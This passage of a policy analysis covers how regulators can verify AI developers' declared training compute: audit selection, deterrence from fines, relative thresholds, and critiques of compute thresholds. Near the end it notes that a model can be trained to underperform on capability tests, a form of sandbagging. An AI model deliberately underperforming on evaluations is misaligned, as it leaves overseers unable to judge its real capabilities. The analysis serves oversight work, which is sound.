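A developer may not have kept the logs behind its compute figure. Under ordinary rules of proof, the missing logs help the developer, because the overseer can't show that the figure is false. Lawmakers could reverse this by having the overseer use the least favourable value that its other evidence allows for any input the developer can't document.

The earlier developer trained on 16,384 H100s for 27 days at 40% utilisation but claimed 25%, so it declared 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP when the true total was 1.5 × 10^25. If it has no utilisation logs, the overseer could assume 60%, the top of the usual range for language models, which gives 2.3 × 10^25. A developer that really ran at 25% and lost its logs would get the same inflated total. This is harsh, but the developer can avoid it by keeping its logs, and the overseer cannot recreate them.

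Erben and colleagues recommend a similar default for the narrower case where 16-bit training shares chips with other work in an 8-bit format, because the utilisation figure cannot separate the two. They would use the peak speed of the smallest format, although this may overstate total compute.

Their list of records to keep covers the inputs to the first notification, along with measured utilisation and the model's architecture. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so they suggest that regulators consider accepting averages for participation and utilisation, together with the total running time, instead of requiring a separate log for every chip. Because averages are easier to invent as well as easier to file, a developer could file them and keep the underlying logs for an auditor.

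The rules also need to let developers correct their figures. Erben and colleagues propose that developers submit a notification before training, a more detailed one when training ends, and another when the model is final. A developer that forecast 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and used 1.2 × 10^25 would then have to report the difference. The overseer should treat a prompt correction much more leniently than an error the developer knew about and did not correct, since otherwise a developer that discovers a mistake has little reason to report it.

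The AI Act already partly allows for bad reference data. The Commission can fine a provider for answering a request incompletely, and it can establish that a requested log is missing without knowing the true compute total. It might also use an unfavourable estimate when designating a model as having systemic risk, because Annex XIII accepts estimates. But a developer that forges a complete set of logs meets every record-keeping rule, so someone has to examine the original records.

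### Choosing whom to audit

An overseer can audit developers at random or choose those that look suspicious. Suppose again that five of 100 declarations are false, and that the overseer can carry out ten full audits, each of which settles whether a declaration is true. Ten random audits would find 0.5 false declarations on average. If the overseer first audited the seven or so declarations that the baseline check flags, and used the remaining audits on others chosen at random, it would find about 1.9.

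That advantage disappears if the reference figures derive from the developers' own declarations. An overseer that audited only flagged developers would not discover this, so it also needs to audit a random sample of developers that passed the check. If their declarations are false as often as those of flagged developers, the reference is useless.

A small random sample cannot prove that nearly every developer is honest. If 30 random audits found no false declarations, the overseer could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in ten declarations were false. If the draw takes place after developers file, random selection does work against a developer that matches its declaration to a published estimate, because the developer can't know when it files whether it will be audited.

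To select audits by risk, the overseer can look for declarations just below the threshold, large gaps between a developer's two estimates, or access to far more chips than the declared run needed. Erben and colleagues also suggest using the model's performance. Scaling laws predict performance from compute, so an overseer can use them in reverse to estimate compute from test results. It could investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and spot-check models declared to be far below the threshold, without asking for trade secrets.

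This signal would often flag developers that are simply efficient. An analysis by Epoch AI and contributors from Google DeepMind compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which probably started from the same model and received extra training in reasoning. The score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%, although the extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. An overseer that inferred compute from o1-high's score would greatly overestimate the compute. Developers with better methods would then face more audits than their competitors, unless the overseer accepted a developer's explanation once and applied it to later models trained the same way.

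Whatever the selection method, the result depends on which records the auditor can see. To test the declared amount, the auditor needs the original cluster logs, the training settings and token counts, some checkpoints to recompute, and any cloud bills, obtained directly from the provider. To look for undeclared runs, the auditor also needs a list of every cluster the developer owns or rents, and records of all jobs on them. The auditor should choose which weeks and chips to examine only after the developer has sealed the records, as in ReplayAudit.

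### The annual audits in Illinois

Illinois will require audits of large AI developers, although these may never involve a compute figure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law in July 2026. From January 2028, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The firm notes that the laws in California and New York contain no equivalent.

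The audits assess compliance with the act, and developers publish redacted reports, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances new AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, which described the bill before it passed. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the developers' duties, which include publishing a framework for catastrophic risks, issuing transparency reports before releasing models and reporting serious safety incidents. The summary mentions no duty to declare training compute. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had met these duties without calculating its compute.

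Compute matters earlier, when a company decides whether the act's heavier duties apply to it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that these duties cover companies that have trained a frontier model and exceed the revenue limit. Illinois modelled its act on California's, which defines frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that wrongly concludes that none of its models qualifies will not hire an auditor who might correct the mistake, so the companies audited will mostly be those that already accept that they are covered.

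### When a fine deters

In the simplest model of deterrence, a developer reports truthfully if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that misreporting leads to a fine, F is the fine and G is what the developer gains by misreporting. The gain includes the cost of the duties it avoids and the value of releasing a model sooner.

The AI Act caps fines at 15 million euros for smaller companies and at 300 million euros for a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros. The table shows the largest gain that each cap would deter if every detected breach led to the maximum fine.

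| Check | Chance of detection | Gain deterred by €15 million | Gain deterred by €300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline reference | 37% | €5.6 million | €111 million |
| Baseline reference with the guard band on declarations | 62% | €9.3 million | €186 million |
| Reference that runs 30% low | 9% | €1.4 million | €27 million |
| The same low reference, plus a 10% chance of a random audit | 18% | €2.7 million | €54 million |

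Random audits add the most deterrence when the reference is poor. A 10% chance of an audit doubles the deterrent effect of the low reference. If the reference derives from the developer's own figure, audits are the only deterrent.

The table overstates deterrence in practice, because most flags may be false and the Commission would need further evidence in every case. If it could prove only half of the breaches it detected, every amount in the last two columns would halve. Fining developers on a flag alone would also weaken deterrence, because honest developers would be fined 5% of the time and lying would add only 32 percentage points to the risk. A fine of 15 million euros would then deter gains of up to 4.8 million euros instead of 5.6 million.

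Damage to a developer's reputation adds to the deterrent effect of a fine. Customers may leave, investors may ask what else is false, and regulators elsewhere may open their own cases. For a large developer, the resulting losses could exceed the fine, although nobody can reliably estimate them in advance. They matter more where fines are low. In Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins, a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million in civil penalties, and a later one at most $3 million. At a 37% chance of detection, a $1 million fine deters gains of up to $370,000, which is very little for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

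Lawmakers can also reduce the gain from misreporting by introducing duties in steps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes an American proposal under which developers of smaller models would register them and run benchmarks, while developers of larger ones would need an approved safety plan and a permit. Crossing each threshold then burdens a developer less than crossing a single threshold that imposes every duty. But each additional threshold creates another group of developers just above it who could avoid its duties by understating their compute slightly, and the check rarely catches small understatements.

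### Absolute and relative thresholds

Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of new models crossing fixed thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP will grow every year. Their median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. An overseer with a fixed staff could therefore audit a shrinking share of them. For a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. At the median, ten audits a year would cover about two thirds of these models.

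Relative thresholds are harder to verify because the overseer needs an accurate figure for the largest run as well as for the model in question, and the largest runs are among the least documented. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run's compute, and that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold should be 5 × 10^25. If the overseer believes an estimate of 10^27 for the largest run, it sets the threshold for all developers at 10^26, and a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP is wrongly exempted even though its developer declared it correctly.

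The leading developer could deliberately cause such an error. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies may time or shape their disclosures to influence the threshold, and that other developers would struggle to plan. They also consider fixed reviews, perhaps twice a year. The frontier roughly doubles in six months, so each review would need to set a threshold that allows for that growth. In their main text, they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. The overseer would then have time to examine a surprising figure before changing the threshold, but developers would have less warning.

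In the meantime, Erben and colleagues would raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because they think 10^25 covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Undeclared runs would also be easier to find, because a 100-day run at the higher threshold would need about 40 MW, well above the size at which satellites reliably reveal a data centre. But models between the two thresholds would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, so the Commission would have to designate any dangerous ones individually.

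Lower thresholds for particular fields make runs harder to check from outside. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. About 29 H100s can do that in 100 days, so satellite images and electricity totals are unlikely to reveal the run. An overseer would depend almost entirely on information from the developer, its cloud company or an employee.

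### The case against compute thresholds

In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that no compute threshold can work for long, even with accurate figures. Compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold eventually covers small companies. If lawmakers raise it, they miss smaller models that have caught up. According to Ball, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4, which he says had 1.8 trillion, on key benchmarks within 18 months. He accepts compute thresholds as a temporary way to identify what the largest companies are about to train.

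Ball also points out that evaders can work out from a threshold how to avoid it. If cloud companies have to identify only customers who rent enough chips for a large run, a developer can split the run among three or four sites. He acknowledges that training across distant sites is difficult and may not work between data centres with different owners. But companies have good commercial reasons to develop this kind of training, since it would let them combine the power supplies of several regions. An overseer therefore can't assume that a run split among sites is a sign of evasion.

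Epoch AI raises three objections of its own. First, operations do not all contribute equally to capability, as the reasoning example shows. This objection is becoming more important because compute for reasoning training has grown about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Second, many rules leave out some of the compute developers use, such as the compute used to train the larger model from which a smaller one learns. Third, a model's abilities after release depend on the tools and computing time available to it.

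*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute developers can save with various techniques. Reusing an existing model can reduce training compute by up to a factor of ten. Enlarging an existing model instead of starting again can save 20% to 76%. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to answer each question usually allows a developer to train with about 100 times less. With such savings, a developer can declare its compute truthfully, stay far below the threshold and still offer a very capable model.

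They would keep the thresholds and adjust the count for these savings. This adjustment would be hard to verify. Suppose a developer enlarges an existing model and uses 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total. If the technique saved 20% of the compute, the model is equivalent to one trained from scratch with 0.63 × 10^25 FLOP. If it saved 76%, the equivalent is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. An overseer would have to know that the developer used the technique and how well it worked, and would probably learn both from the developer. Compute used to answer questions is harder still to verify, because it depends on what users do after the model's release.

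Erben and colleagues exclude that compute because they consider it part of a later stage than model development, but they would count similar techniques used during training. They rely on the Commission's power to designate capable models that fall below the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats the threshold as a filter that leads to closer examination, and Epoch AI largely agrees despite its objections. This answers the critics fairly well, because a filter can be useful without measuring capability exactly. But a developer that understates its compute may avoid that examination, so the overseer still needs a way to select models that does not depend on developers' declarations.

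### Company size, cost and capability tests

Epoch AI suggests regulating the company instead of the model to avoid arguments over which operations to count. A company's revenue is comparatively easy to verify, because financial auditors and tax authorities already examine it. But a well-funded developer may train a very large model before it has much revenue. California and Illinois use revenue only to add duties for companies that have already trained a frontier model, so their laws still depend on a compute figure.

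Lawmakers could instead set a threshold for all the computing a company does in a year. The overseer would not have to divide the total among models or separate training from other work. In the earlier example of a site that draws 100 MW, the share of the site used for the run was the largest source of uncertainty. Removing that uncertainty lowers σ from 0.38 to about 0.20. The chance of catching a developer that declares 63% of its true compute then rises from 33% to 72%, if the overseer knows all the company's sites. The drawback is that companies that mainly run other people's models for users could pass the threshold without training anything.

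Erben and colleagues see little advantage in a threshold based on the cost of training, although it seems easier to check because purchases leave invoices. Accountants would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and a company that owns its chips has no bill for using them. A fixed cost threshold would also gradually allow more compute, because the amount that a given sum buys grows by about 35% a year. After three years, the money that once paid for 10^25 FLOP would pay for nearly 2.5 × 10^25.

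Capability tests are useful to an overseer without reliable reference data because it can run them itself on a released model. A high score is independent evidence that the model belongs in the upper tier, whatever its developer declared. A low score is much weaker evidence that the model belongs in a lower one. Erben and colleagues note that results depend on how the tester words the questions, and that a developer can train a model to underperform or submit a different version from the one it releases. Using many different benchmarks makes the result less dependent on any one of them. The tests also can't identify a dangerous model before it is trained, which an overseer can at least try to do with a compute forecast.
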